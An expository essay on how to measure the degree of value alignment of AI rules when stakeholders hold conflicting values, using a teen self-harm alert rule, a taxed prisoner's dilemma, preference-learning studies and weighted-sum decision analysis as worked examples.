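# Measuring value alignment when stakeholders hold conflicting values

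## What an alignment score has to combine

Value alignment is the task of getting an AI system, or the rules that govern it, to serve what people value. A degree of value alignment is a number that measures how far a given system or rule does so. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on the subject and found broad agreement on the general aim but diverse and often shallow definitions. A degree of alignment is simplest to define when one person judges one rule by one standard, but rules that matter usually affect many people, who judge them by several standards and disagree about each.

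OpenAI announced a rule of this sort for ChatGPT in September 2025. If a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the user's parents, and if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities. Altman (2025), the company's chief executive, presented the rule in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and acknowledged that "not everyone will agree with how we are resolving that conflict". Meta began sending similar alerts to parents in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). A human reviews every conversation that Meta's software flags, and the company will err on the side of caution when a teenager's intent is unclear. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck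 and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that November that Google appears to be building something similar.

Some parents want exactly this. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* describes parents who would give their children a fair amount of freedom with a chatbot and ask to be told only about self-harm or something equally grave. The Cato Institute, however, warns that bills restricting minors' use of chatbots could harm the privacy of the young people they are supposed to protect, because companies would have to collect more data. Cato is criticizing such legislation in general, but the same concern applies to a rule requiring a company to scan teenagers' conversations.

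Two invented stakeholders, Ana and Ben, score the alert rule on privacy and safety, from 0 (it does nothing for the value) to 1 (it serves the value as well as any rule could). Ana gives it 1 on privacy because everything except talk of self-harm stays between the teenager and the chatbot, and 0 on safety because she expects teenagers who know about the alerts to stop confiding. Ben gives it 1 on safety because he expects the alert to bring help in time, and 0 on privacy because he thinks teenagers have none if the company must read conversations to find the dangerous ones.

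### Values, norms and value systems

A value is a standard, such as privacy or equality, by which someone judges one state of the world better than another. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of equality between women and men. Someone who holds this value prefers a world with equal pay to one without, but the value gives them no reason to care whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. A norm is a rule that changes which actions people may take or what those actions lead to. The paper's example is a 20% income tax, under which the same salary payment leaves the earner with less money. The alert rule is also a norm, since it changes what happens when a teenager types a certain kind of message. A stakeholder is a person or group whose values the score should count. McKinlay and colleagues found that alignment papers mostly focus on developers and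 users, which would leave out the parents in the alert dispute.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) formally separates each stakeholder's value system into two parts. The first is a grid of interpretations, which are judgements of how well each option serves each value. The second is a list of positive weights, adding up to 1, for how much each value counts. In the paper's worked example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, judging each option from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. The second and third friends both give the private car a 3 for safety, but one of them gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3, so on this point they differ only in weights. The first friend gives the private car a 7 for safety and the fourth gives it a 1, so they disagree about what safety means in this case.

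Changing the weights on values can settle some disagreements but not others. The second friend scores the private car 6, 3 and 3 on power, tradition and safety, and car sharing 2, 5 and 5. This friend gives power a weight of 0.2, so car sharing wins by 4.4 to 3.6, but the private car would win if that weight rose above one third. The first and fourth friends will pick opposite options whatever weights they adopt, because one scores the private car 7 and car sharing 1 on every value and the other does the reverse.

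Ana and Ben also differ in their interpretations, and part of their disagreement is factual. Evidence on whether teenagers keep confiding in a chatbot that may alert their parents could change Ana's or Ben's safety score. It would do much less to resolve a disagreement between two people who agreed on every score in the table but cared about privacy to different extents.

How far a group shares its interpretations therefore matters a good deal when scoring a rule on its behalf. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) call the meaning of a set of values in a given domain their grounding. They assume that people within a society typically agree on the grounding in a domain, so only the weights vary, though they do measure how well a shared grounding fits each person's comparisons. The assumption may be harmless for their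 test case, choosing a train route. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe two people who argue from the same value about a polluting factory. One defends it as good for the community because it brings jobs, and the other opposes it as bad for the community because it pollutes. The assumption fits this case less well, and the alert rule seems closer to it than to choosing a train route.

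### The score table and the order of aggregation

The separate scores form a score table, with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each value. The table for Ana and Ben has four cells. Below, the last column combines each person's scores across values, and the bottom row combines the scores for each value across people. Either can be the first step in reducing the table.

| | Privacy | Safety | Mean over values |
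|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 or 0 |

Reducing the cells to one number takes two aggregations, one over values and one over people. Each needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many scores into one. Suppose an evaluator wants to average over values but judge a group by its worst-off member. If she averages each person's scores first, Ana and Ben both get 0.5, so the group scores 0.5. If she first takes the lowest score on each value, she gets 0 for privacy and 0 for safety, which average to 0. The same four judgements and two rules give different results depending on the order. With these rules, averaging first can never give the lower result, because each person's score on a value is at least the lowest score on that value, and so each person's average is at least the average of those lowest scores.

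Sierra and colleagues define both routes in general form and note that they agree when both steps use the arithmetic mean. The result is then the sum of all the cells divided by the number of cells, here 0.5. Taking the lowest score at both steps also gives the same answer by either route, 0. The order starts to matter when one step uses the mean and the other uses the lowest score.

Even with means, averaging over people first is sure to give the same score as averaging over values first only if everyone weights the values the same way. Suppose the rule scores 1 on privacy and 0 on safety for Ana, and the reverse for Ben. If Ana puts 0.8 of her weight on privacy and Ben puts 0.8 of his on safety, each rates the rule at 0.8 overall, and the mean of their ratings is 0.8. Averaging over people first gives 0.5 for privacy and 0.5 for safety. Ana's and Ben's separate weights can no longer be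 applied, and any common set of weights gives 0.5 overall. The averages for privacy and safety don't show that the rule does well on the value each person cares about most.

Economists who measure poverty met the same problem earlier, with people in the rows and attributes such as health and education in the columns. Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, showed that the two orders of aggregation are guaranteed to agree only under "extremely stringent conditions". Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, argued against starting with the columns. They compare a society in which one person is deprived of everything and the other of nothing with a society in which each is deprived of one thing. The alignment equivalent is to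 compare Ana and Ben's table with one in which Ana scores the rule 1 on both values and Ben scores it 0 on both. Each column still holds a 1 and a 0, so a procedure that starts with the columns and ignores whose score is whose cannot tell the tables apart. Averaging each row and then taking the lower result gives 0.5 for the original table and 0 for the other.

Their theorem is that no column-first procedure can have all three of the following properties. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when two people trade places on every attribute. Non-invariance requires that a trade on a single attribute sometimes change the result. Positive responsiveness requires overall deprivation to rise whenever the society's figure for one attribute rises and its figure for no other attribute falls. Suppose the society's health figure depended on which of two people was sick, and let the two be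 alike in everything but health. Swapping their health is then the same as swapping the people, so anonymity requires the overall result to stay the same. But the swap changes the health figure and no other, so positive responsiveness requires the result to change. The column figures therefore cannot depend on who holds which level. Then no swap within one column can change the result, which violates non-invariance.

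One can resist the argument by rejecting non-invariance. Pattanaik and colleagues think non-invariance is most compelling when two attributes are substitutes, so that lacking one hurts more when a person also lacks the other, and they admit that intuition is less clear for complements. Still, in a dispute over alignment, it seems hard to maintain that it never matters whether all the failures fall on one stakeholder. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2016), in *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity*, call insensitivity to such accumulation a crucial drawback of the column-first order. Decancq and Lugo (2012), in *Inequality of well-being*, built two indices that differ only in the order of aggregation, and they also favour aggregating across each person's dimensions first.

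Starting with the rows has its own difficulty, because someone must decide whose weights to use within each row. Decancq and colleagues explain that respecting each person's own preferences can conflict with a simple egalitarian principle, that a transfer from someone better off in every dimension to someone worse off is an improvement. The conflict arises as soon as two people's preferences differ. Starting with the rows can also be impractical. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *The “Column-First” Approach to the Measurement of Social Well-Being and Deprivation*, attribute the popularity of starting with the columns to limits in the data. For example, a company that surveyed teenagers about privacy and their parents about safety would have two full columns but no complete row.

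### What the numbers mean

The arithmetic that makes sense for a table of scores depends on their scale. On an ordinal scale, the numbers record only order, like places in a race, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Minima and medians survive such relabelling, but comparisons of means may not. On a four-point scale, for example, scores of 3 and 3 have a higher mean than scores of 1 and 4, but a lower mean if the top grade is relabelled as 10. An interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Means can then be compared, but one score can't be called twice another because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, like length, has a true zero, so ratios and products are meaningful too. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, which means they record how much better one option is as well as which is better.

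Studies of alignment start from different scales. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues begin with an order, in which one option is at least as aligned with a value as another, and then assume that a numerical function underlies it. Sierra and colleagues begin with numbers from -1 to 1, where 0 marks indifference between two states. Their definition does not establish whether a gap of 0.2 is as large for Ben as for Ana, but averaging their scores assumes that it is. The worst-off rule does not require equal gaps, but to identify the worse-off person, an evaluator must assume that a score of 0.5 represents the same level for Ana and Ben. Both assumptions are interpersonal comparisons, which are claims about how one person's gain or position compares with another's.

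### Three uses of a score

Someone choosing between two norms needs only a ranking. For this purpose, Sierra and colleagues define relative alignment as one norm's score minus the other's. If one norm scores -0.1 on privacy and another scores -0.4, the first norm's relative alignment is 0.3. That is enough to choose between them, but it doesn't show that both make privacy worse.

A regulator deciding whether to permit a norm has to compare it with a fixed threshold, and the lead of 0.3 doesn't show whether the norm meets one. She needs a scale whose levels are meaningful on their own, and she has to specify whose scores must reach the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, the alert rule passes when the four cells are averaged but fails when every stakeholder must reach 0.4 on every value. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*,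 would frame the whole subject this way, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve that.

A mediator, or a company revising its rule, wants to find the conflict. An overall score of 0.5 is almost useless for that, because four scores of 0.5 would produce the same result as Ana's and Ben's ones and zeros. Adding a measure of spread would show that people disagree, but only the individual cells show that they disagree about both values, and in opposite directions.

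### Four answers

Researchers give roughly four answers to whether an alignment score can cover many values and many people, and some hold more than one. Sierra and colleagues build the score from the states of the world that a norm leads to. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) returns to this approach, and *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* singles it out for giving a mathematical form to what others leave vague. A second answer is to weight the values and add them up. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this within each value system, and the OECD's Better Life Index, one of the cases in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), does it for whole countries by averaging. A third answer comes from social choice theorists, who expect every method to be unfair in some respect because Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short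 list of fairness conditions together. Tzeng and Dignum accordingly treat aggregation as a normative problem that optimisation alone cannot solve. The fourth answer is to report more than one number. Some values may have no common measure, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues argue that a single consensus may represent nobody and that it is therefore better to let people form several groups, each with a value system its members can accept.

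## Scoring a norm by the states it leads to

Ana and Ben simply asserted the four numbers in their score table, so neither can check the other's. Sierra and colleagues calculate such numbers from a model of what a norm changes in the world and from a stakeholder's preferences, which state how much better or worse the stakeholder finds each change, judging by a given value. If Ana and Ben disagree about whether teenagers will stop confiding in the chatbot, they disagree about the model. They might instead expect the same events but disagree about whether a conversation is still private once software has scanned it, which is a disagreement about preferences.

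This separation is the best argument for a computed score. Anyone who doubts a result can change one assumption, run the calculation again and see whether the ranking of norms changes. A policymaker can also compare norms that nobody has tried. The claim that a tax promotes equality can't be tested this way until someone defines equality, and in Sierra and colleagues' experiment the preferred tax depends on that definition.

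### From states to a degree of alignment

The model of the world consists of states, actions and transitions. A transition specifies which state follows a given action in a given state. A norm replaces some transitions with others. Under the alert rule, for example, a teenager's message about suicide leads to a state in which the parents know about it.

The measure represents each value with a separate function for each stakeholder. The function takes two states and returns a number from -1 to 1, which is positive if the second state is better than the first by that value and negative if it is worse. Sierra and colleagues say that the number should depend on properties of the states that are relevant to the value. They leave the details to future work, so whoever applies the measure has to write the function.

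A path is a chain of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. The degree of alignment of a norm with a value, for one stakeholder, is the mean preference change over all transitions on all paths that the norm leaves possible:

degree of alignment = (sum of the preference changes on all paths) / (total number of transitions on those paths)

Suppose a norm leaves two paths open. The first has two transitions, with changes of 0.2 and 0.4, and the second has one, with a change of -0.3. The changes sum to 0.3 over three transitions, so the degree of alignment is 0.1, and the norm slightly promotes the value.

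Listing every path soon becomes impractical. If two players each choose between two actions, a round has four possible outcomes, and a ten-round game has more than a million possible paths. Sierra and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo sampling. They draw paths of a fixed length at random, add up the preference changes along them, and divide by the number of sampled paths times their length.

The definition extends to several norms, values or stakeholders at once. If every averaging step uses the arithmetic mean, a group's degree of alignment is the mean of its members' scores.

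### Three taxes and four meanings of equality

Sierra and colleagues test the measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other player earns nothing. A state of the world consists of each player's total earnings so far.

The three norms are no tax, an incremental tax and a flat tax. The incremental tax takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9 and nothing from smaller gains. The flat tax takes a third of every gain. The players keep the following amounts, with the first player's listed first.

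| | Both cooperate | Only the second defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 0, 9 | 3, 3 |
| Incremental tax | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Flat tax | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 2, 2 |

The paper then lists four things a player might mean by equality. Let x and y be the judging player's and the other player's wealth before a round, and x′ and y′ their wealth after it.

- The equality reading favours states in which the players' wealth is more equal: |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′).
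- A second reading favours more equality only if the judging player's own gain is no lower: (1 − |y′ − x′| / max(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / max(x′, x).
- A third favours personal gain only if equality is no lower: (x′ − x) / (2 max(x′, x)) − (y′ − y) / (2 max(y′, y)).
- The own-gain reading favours personal gain whatever happens to equality: (x′ − x) / max(x′, x).

For example, if both players start a round with 10 and only the second defects, their wealth without a tax becomes 10 and 19. The gap, as a fraction of the richer player's wealth, rises from 0 to 9/19, so the equality reading gives 0 − 9/19, or -0.47. If the second player holds the own-gain reading, the same round scores (19 − 10)/19, or 0.47. The taxes bring both scores closer to zero.

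| | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth after the round | 10, 19 | 10, 14 | 10, 16 |
| First player, equality reading | -0.47 | -0.29 | -0.38 |
| Second player, own-gain reading | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Mean of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The incremental tax is best for the first player, followed by the flat tax and then no tax. The order is reversed for the second player. But the group mean is 0 under all three norms, the same score a norm would get if it changed nothing either player cared about. Someone who saw only the group mean would have no reason to choose one norm over another.

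The scores cancel exactly because the players start with equal wealth and only one of them gains. If the second player starts with 5 and the first with 10, the same untaxed defection takes the second to 14 and leaves the first at 10. The gap narrows from a half to 4/14 of the richer player's wealth, so the equality reading gives 0.21, and the second player is pleased as well. Whether two stakeholders conflict over a norm can therefore depend on the starting state.

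The two intermediate formulas do not quite match their descriptions. In the untaxed round from 10 and 10, equality falls, so a player who wants personal gain only if equality does not fall should not welcome the change. But the third formula gives the second player 0.24, because it measures how far that player has pulled ahead, and the second formula gives 0.25. This is a small problem in a toy example, but the calculation uses the formula, so a stakeholder who agreed only to the description would get a score for a value they do not hold.

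In the full experiment, Sierra and colleagues sample 20,000 games of ten rounds and report how the norms rank for the first player. Each player either chooses at random or always makes the same choice. Under the equality reading, the incremental tax ranks first whenever one player chooses at random and the other does not, while no tax and the flat tax tie. Under both intermediate readings, all three norms tie unless the second player always defects and the first chooses at random, when the incremental tax again ranks first. Under the own-gain reading, a first player who always cooperates does best with no tax and worst with the incremental tax. If the second player always defects and the first chooses at random, no tax and the incremental tax tie, because the first player then earns only 0 or 3 a round and the incremental tax applies to neither amount.

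When both players choose at random, the norms tie on every reading. Sierra and colleagues explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society whichever norm applies. This explains the tie on the equality reading better than the tie on the own-gain reading, since a player keeps an average of 4.5 per round without tax but only 2.5 under the incremental tax. Sierra and colleagues do not give the players' starting wealth or say how close two scores must be to count as a tie, so the rankings do not show how large the differences are.

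### What the mean does to a path

The equality reading has a property that makes its scores easier to interpret. Give each state a score of its own, equal to minus the gap between the players as a share of the richer one's wealth. The preference for one state over another is then the second state's score minus the first's. When these differences are added along a path, every state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the end and the start remain:

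(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) = uₙ − u₀

The total therefore doesn't depend on the route. Suppose the second player alone defects in one round and the first player alone defects in the next. Untaxed wealth goes from 10 and 10 to 10 and 19, and then to 19 and 19. The preference changes are -0.47 and 0.47, which sum to 0, as they would if the players had been equal throughout. That may be acceptable for wealth, but it would be hard to accept for safety if a teenager came to harm in the middle state. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the variance of the preference changes might be informative, since someone may prefer steady improvement to fluctuation. Variance would distinguish this path from one in which the players stayed equal.

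The cancellation also limits the size of the score. The state scores lie between -1 and 0, so a path's total must lie between -1 and 1, and its mean over ten rounds between -0.1 and 0.1. Suppose both players start with 10 and only the second player defects, in all ten rounds. The final fortunes are 10 and 100 without tax, 10 and 50 with the incremental tax, and 10 and 70 with the flat tax. The means are -0.090, -0.080 and -0.086. The flat tax was ahead of no tax by 0.10 after one round, but is ahead by only 0.004 after ten. Such small differences may be why the paper reports so many ties. On this reading, no norm could reach a threshold of 0.4 over ten rounds, however much equality it produced. Because the limit on the mean depends on the length of the paths, a regulator who wants a fixed threshold has to choose that length first.

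The own-gain reading doesn't cancel in this way. A rise from 10 to 28 in one step scores 0.64. The same rise in two steps, by way of 19, scores 0.47 and then 0.32, for a total of 0.80. The total therefore depends on how the modeller divides the gain into steps.

Multiplying both fortunes by the same number, by contrast, does not change the state score under the equality reading. Fortunes of 10 and 19 score the same as fortunes of 1,000 and 1,900, because the multiplier appears in both the gap and the richer player's wealth. Many measures of inequality have this property by design, and an evaluator who also cares about prosperity can score it as a separate value. But all four formulas have the property, including the one for personal gain. If the players start with nothing, the flat tax multiplies every later fortune by two thirds. Once both players have earned something, the tax therefore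 scores the same as no tax, even for a player who cares only about money. The paper ranks no tax above the flat tax in some own-gain cases, so its players presumably start with something.

### How likely each path is

Sierra and colleagues give every path and every transition equal weight, which they describe as a simplification. In the game, this means players choose at random under every norm. Yet the paper assumes norms work through incentives, and players who choose at random cannot respond to incentives.

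The assumption affects the result. Under all three norms, a player keeps more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two purely self-interested players would always defect. If they started level, they would stay level, and every norm would score 0 under the equality reading. The incremental tax leads because of games in which one player cooperates and the other defects. It also leaves players with 3 each whether both cooperate or both defect, so it removes the extra 3 per round that they would get for cooperating together without a tax. A model in which players adapted to the norm could treat that as a disadvantage.

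Sierra and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who knows how likely each transition is could give less weight to less probable paths. They also suggest giving more weight to states that matter more, for instance those in the distant future. Both suggestions seem sensible, but they add to the judgements behind the score. The weight given to the distant future is itself a value judgement that stakeholders can disagree about.

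*Measuring Value Alignment* restates the approach using Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action, usually with some randomness. Its example is a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Always driving slowly keeps the car safe, so the preference never changes and the norm scores 0 on safety. Driving fast when safe can take the car to the unsafe state, a change of -0.2, and from there to an accident, a change of -0.4. This norm scores about -0.22, averaged over four paths.

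The restatement changes the average slightly. Sierra and colleagues pool all transitions, so longer paths count for more. *Measuring Value Alignment* averages within each path and then across paths, so every path counts equally. Suppose one path stops at the unsafe state and another goes on to the accident. Pooling the three transitions gives -0.8/3, or about -0.27, while averaging path by path gives the mean of -0.2 and -0.3, or -0.25.

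The example specifies that driving fast takes a safe car to the unsafe state with probability 0.8 and an unsafe car to an accident with probability 0.6. The score ignores these probabilities because it treats all paths as equally likely. Suppose a safe car makes two fast moves and stays in the same state if nothing goes wrong on a move. The four possible paths have total changes of 0, -0.2, -0.2 and -0.6. Equal weights give a mean of -0.125 per move. With the stated probabilities, the path to the accident has a 48% chance, and the mean falls to -0.19 per move. Equal weighting therefore makes fast driving look about a third less harmful than it is. The paper acknowledges that its deterministic transitions are too simple and that nobody has yet tested the measure empirically.

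### Consequences and a common measure

Sierra and colleagues judge norms entirely by their outcomes. They concede in a footnote that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that share a common measure, though not to a particular way of combining them. They seem to concede more than they need to. Scoring a tax with respect to equality for one player only requires comparing states by equality, and a whole table of scores can be filled in this way without a common measure. The commitment arises when someone averages equality with privacy. Putting both on a scale from -1 to 1 does not settle how much of one is worth how much of the other.

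The paper ends with three questions for future work: which set of norms is best aligned with a group, which subgroup is best aligned with a set of norms, and which aggregation rule is optimal. As written, the third question defines the optimal rule as the one that gives the highest alignment score. A rule that reports only the most satisfied stakeholder's score never gives a lower score than the mean or the minimum, so it would count as optimal if it were among the candidates. The second question has a similar flaw if the group score is a mean, because the highest-scoring stakeholder alone always scores at least as high as any larger group. The measure can help people choose a norm, but they need some other basis for choosing the aggregation rule first.

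Another objection is that some values do not concern outcomes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the examples of applauding a performance and bowing in greeting. People do these things to express appreciation or respect, and need not expect any benefit. A parent might likewise object to software reading a child's messages even if the child never finds out and nothing else follows. Including whether software has read the messages in the description of the state would handle that single case. However, *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that preferences and utility functions cannot encode the reasons behind values without impractically large state spaces. It also objects that a model of preferences alone would treat a society's rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste. A degree of alignment has the same limitation, because the scores change when people's preferences change, and the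 calculation does not show whether the new preferences are better justified.

A norm promotion function scores a norm by the action it regulates, without considering states. For each value, an evaluator rates how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both from -1 to 1. In a simple linear version, an obligation's score is the rating for performing the action minus the rating for skipping it, divided by two. A prohibition gets the negative of that score, and a permission gets a fixed fraction of the obligation's score. If Ben rates alerting parents 0.8 on safety and failing to alert them -0.6, then obliging the company to send alerts scores 0.7, forbidding it scores -0.7, and permitting it scores 0.35 with a fraction of one half.

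Such a function can represent the view that betraying a confidence is wrong in itself, and it requires no guess about which paths people will take. But it loses the main advantage of the state-based measure, because the low rating Ana gives alerts on safety would again include her prediction that teenagers will stop confiding, and Ben could not separate that prediction from the value.

### Learning the preferences from examples

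In the tax experiment, the designers wrote the preference functions by hand, so someone who wanted a particular tax to win could choose a definition of equality that favored it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) instead try to infer the functions from examples.

Their method has two stages. The first takes pairs of paths, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one path serves a given value than the other. If the paths' true scores are a and b, the number is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Scores of 1 and 0 give 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. A neural network then learns a score for each transition so that the totals along the paths reproduce these numbers. The second stage takes the observed behaviour of a particular agent and searches for the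 weights on the values that would make this behaviour the best choice. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour.

They test the method on simulated agents. Firefighters in a burning building weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). Drivers on part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned functions correctly order over 98% of random pairs of paths for the firefighters and all of them for the drivers.

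The weights are harder to recover. The method finds the firefighters' weights almost exactly. But one simulated driver gives sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the method infers 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights predict the same routes, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. However, they misstate what the driver values, and could lead to bad decisions if a new road saved time but used more fuel.

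Weights also depend on the units of the scores, so saying that efficiency counts double means little without the units. In an example from the same paper, a route through the city scores -1.8 on efficiency and -2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores -2.1 and -1.2. For a traveller who weights efficiency twice as heavily, the totals are -5.6 and -5.4, so the motorway wins. Halving the unit of travel time would double the efficiency scores. With the same weights, the totals would then be -9.2 and -9.6, and the city route would win.

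The earlier work on train routes, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, used real choices by 388 travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The method learned scores for time, cost and comfort, sorted the travellers into clusters, and gave each cluster its own weights. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of choices on average, and three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers were in a cluster that put nearly all its weight on comfort, 88 in one that mostly valued time, and 38 in one that mostly valued cost. The method had no information about why people were travelling, yet business trips made up 23% of the time cluster, compared with 9% overall. This is some evidence that the clusters reflect real differences between travellers.

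The gain from clustering is modest, though, and a further comparison suggests why. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, a network that gives each route a single score, on everyone's choices together. It ignored the three values and matched 96.4% of choices. This model treated all the travellers as one person, so differences in their weights probably do not explain most of the choices that the clusters missed, unless the network had memorised individual answers. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of a few easily understood values. But the reward model's scores agreed with the definitions of time, cost and comfort only about half the time or less, so its predictions did not show which value a choice served.

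A further difficulty is that comparisons recording only which option is better on a value fit many different scores, some of which cannot reproduce a person's overall ranking with any weights. Suppose the scores on two values are 1 and 0 for option A, 0 and 1 for option B, and 0.3 and 0.3 for option C. Someone who weights the values 0.6 and 0.4 would rank A first, B second and C last. C could instead score 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the order on either value, but no weights would then produce the same overall ranking, because A beats B only if the first value weighs more, and B beats C only if the second does. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this example to argue for learning the scores and the weights together. On the train data, learning the scores first and the weights afterwards matched only 75.0% of choices. When the two are learned together, people's overall choices help determine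 what the method takes each value to mean. In the model with one set of weights, comfort received nearly all the weight, possibly because the researchers had left its meaning open in 28% of the comparisons and the network could score comfort there in whatever way best predicted choices.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the clusters to sequences of decisions and learn a policy for each cluster, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Their method matched 96.8% of the comparisons made by 15 simulated firefighters and 90.8% of those made by 28 simulated drivers. An existing method that learns several objectives without clustering matched 92.2% and 89.0%. The new method reduced the drivers' fourteen value systems to between four and six. The policies were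 less reliable than the predictions. Among the firefighters, only 47% of the clusters' policies were on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one value without loss on another, although the rest were close to it.

These methods reduce the designer's role in specifying preferences, but the experiments still depended on it. In the train study, the researchers decided that a route is more comfortable if it has fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains, and they applied this rule to all the travellers. The learned scores matched the rule perfectly, but this does not show that the travellers would agree with it. In the simulations, the designers of the simulated worlds set the true scores.

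Like the train study, the two 2026 papers assume that people largely share an interpretation of each value. Ana and Ben do not, so one shared safety function can match only one of their judgments about whether a chatbot is safer with alerts. An evaluator would at least see from the poor fit that Ana and Ben mean different things by safety, or expect different things to happen, before she averages their scores. Learning a separate interpretation for each person is listed as future work.

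## Weighting several values and adding them up

Even if Ana and Ben agreed on how well the alert rule serves each value, they would still have to decide how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth. A company that introduces the rule also makes that decision, even if nobody writes it down. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for making such decisions openly, by judging options on several criteria and usually giving each criterion a weight. Keeney, in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, observed that people usually weigh the pros and cons of environmental projects informally, although the groups affected often have very different preferences. He proposed quantifying each group's preferences. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) wrote *Decisions with multiple objectives* for a confused decision maker who wants to find out which trade-offs he really accepts.

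An explicit weight also gives critics something definite to dispute. If a company stated that it counts safety twice as heavily as privacy, a parent could object to the ratio, or argue that another rule would score higher under the same ratio. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, note that many recent users of MCDA want to explore a problem and look for consensus as well as make a choice. People may have no definite ratio in mind, in which case the method turns a vague attitude into a precise number. Researchers have been testing this since the 1970s, with mixed results.

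### The additive model

The most common way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight n × score n)

The weights add up to 1, and each score runs from 0 for the worst level of a value to 1 or 100 for the best. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) defines a weight as the relative importance of improving one criterion from its worst level to its best. A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, so a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on privacy, a 20-point gain on safety makes up for a 30-point loss on privacy.

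Adding up weighted scores only makes sense if the trade-offs between any of the values do not depend on the levels of the others, a condition called mutual preferential independence. Suppose a company scores versions of its alert system on privacy, on the share of teenagers in danger that the software detects, and on how fast someone responds to an alert. A parent may give up a good deal of privacy for better detection if someone responds within minutes, but almost none if nobody responds for a week. Fixed weights cannot represent both judgements. The company could fix this by merging detection and response into one criterion, the share of teenagers who get help in time.

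An analyst can test for independence by asking questions, as Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) did with a choice of apartments in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. For example, they might find the cut in rent that a participant considers exactly as good as a shorter commute when the shops are far away, then ask whether the participant is still indifferent when both options have shops nearby.

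Preferential independence justifies using a sum to rank options, but it does not make the gaps between totals meaningful. If a parent's satisfaction equals safety multiplied by privacy, both on a scale from just above 0 to 1, then adding the logarithms of the two scores ranks all options exactly as the parent does. But raising safety from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.1 to the parent's satisfaction when privacy is 0.2 and 0.4 when privacy is 0.8, while the sum of logarithms rises by the same amount in both cases. The gaps are meaningful only if the strength of a preference for more safety does not depend on the level of privacy, a condition analysts call difference independence. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to published applications that defend an additive model by citing preferential independence alone. That omission would matter for a score for degree of alignment, because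 people average such scores and compare the gaps between them.

### Why a weight needs a scale

Suppose an evaluator compares two AI systems on safety and privacy, scoring each value from 0 to 100 and weighting the two equally. System B has the higher total. She then decides that no system worth considering would score below 50 on safety, so she rescales safety so that the old 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. If she keeps the weights equal, System A now has the higher total.

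| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, original scale | 90 | 80 |
| Privacy | 60 | 75 |
| Total, equal weights | 75 | 77.5 |
| Safety, restated scale | 80 | 60 |
| Total, restated safety, equal weights | 70 | 67.5 |
| Total, restated safety, weights 1/3 and 2/3 | 66.7 | 70 |

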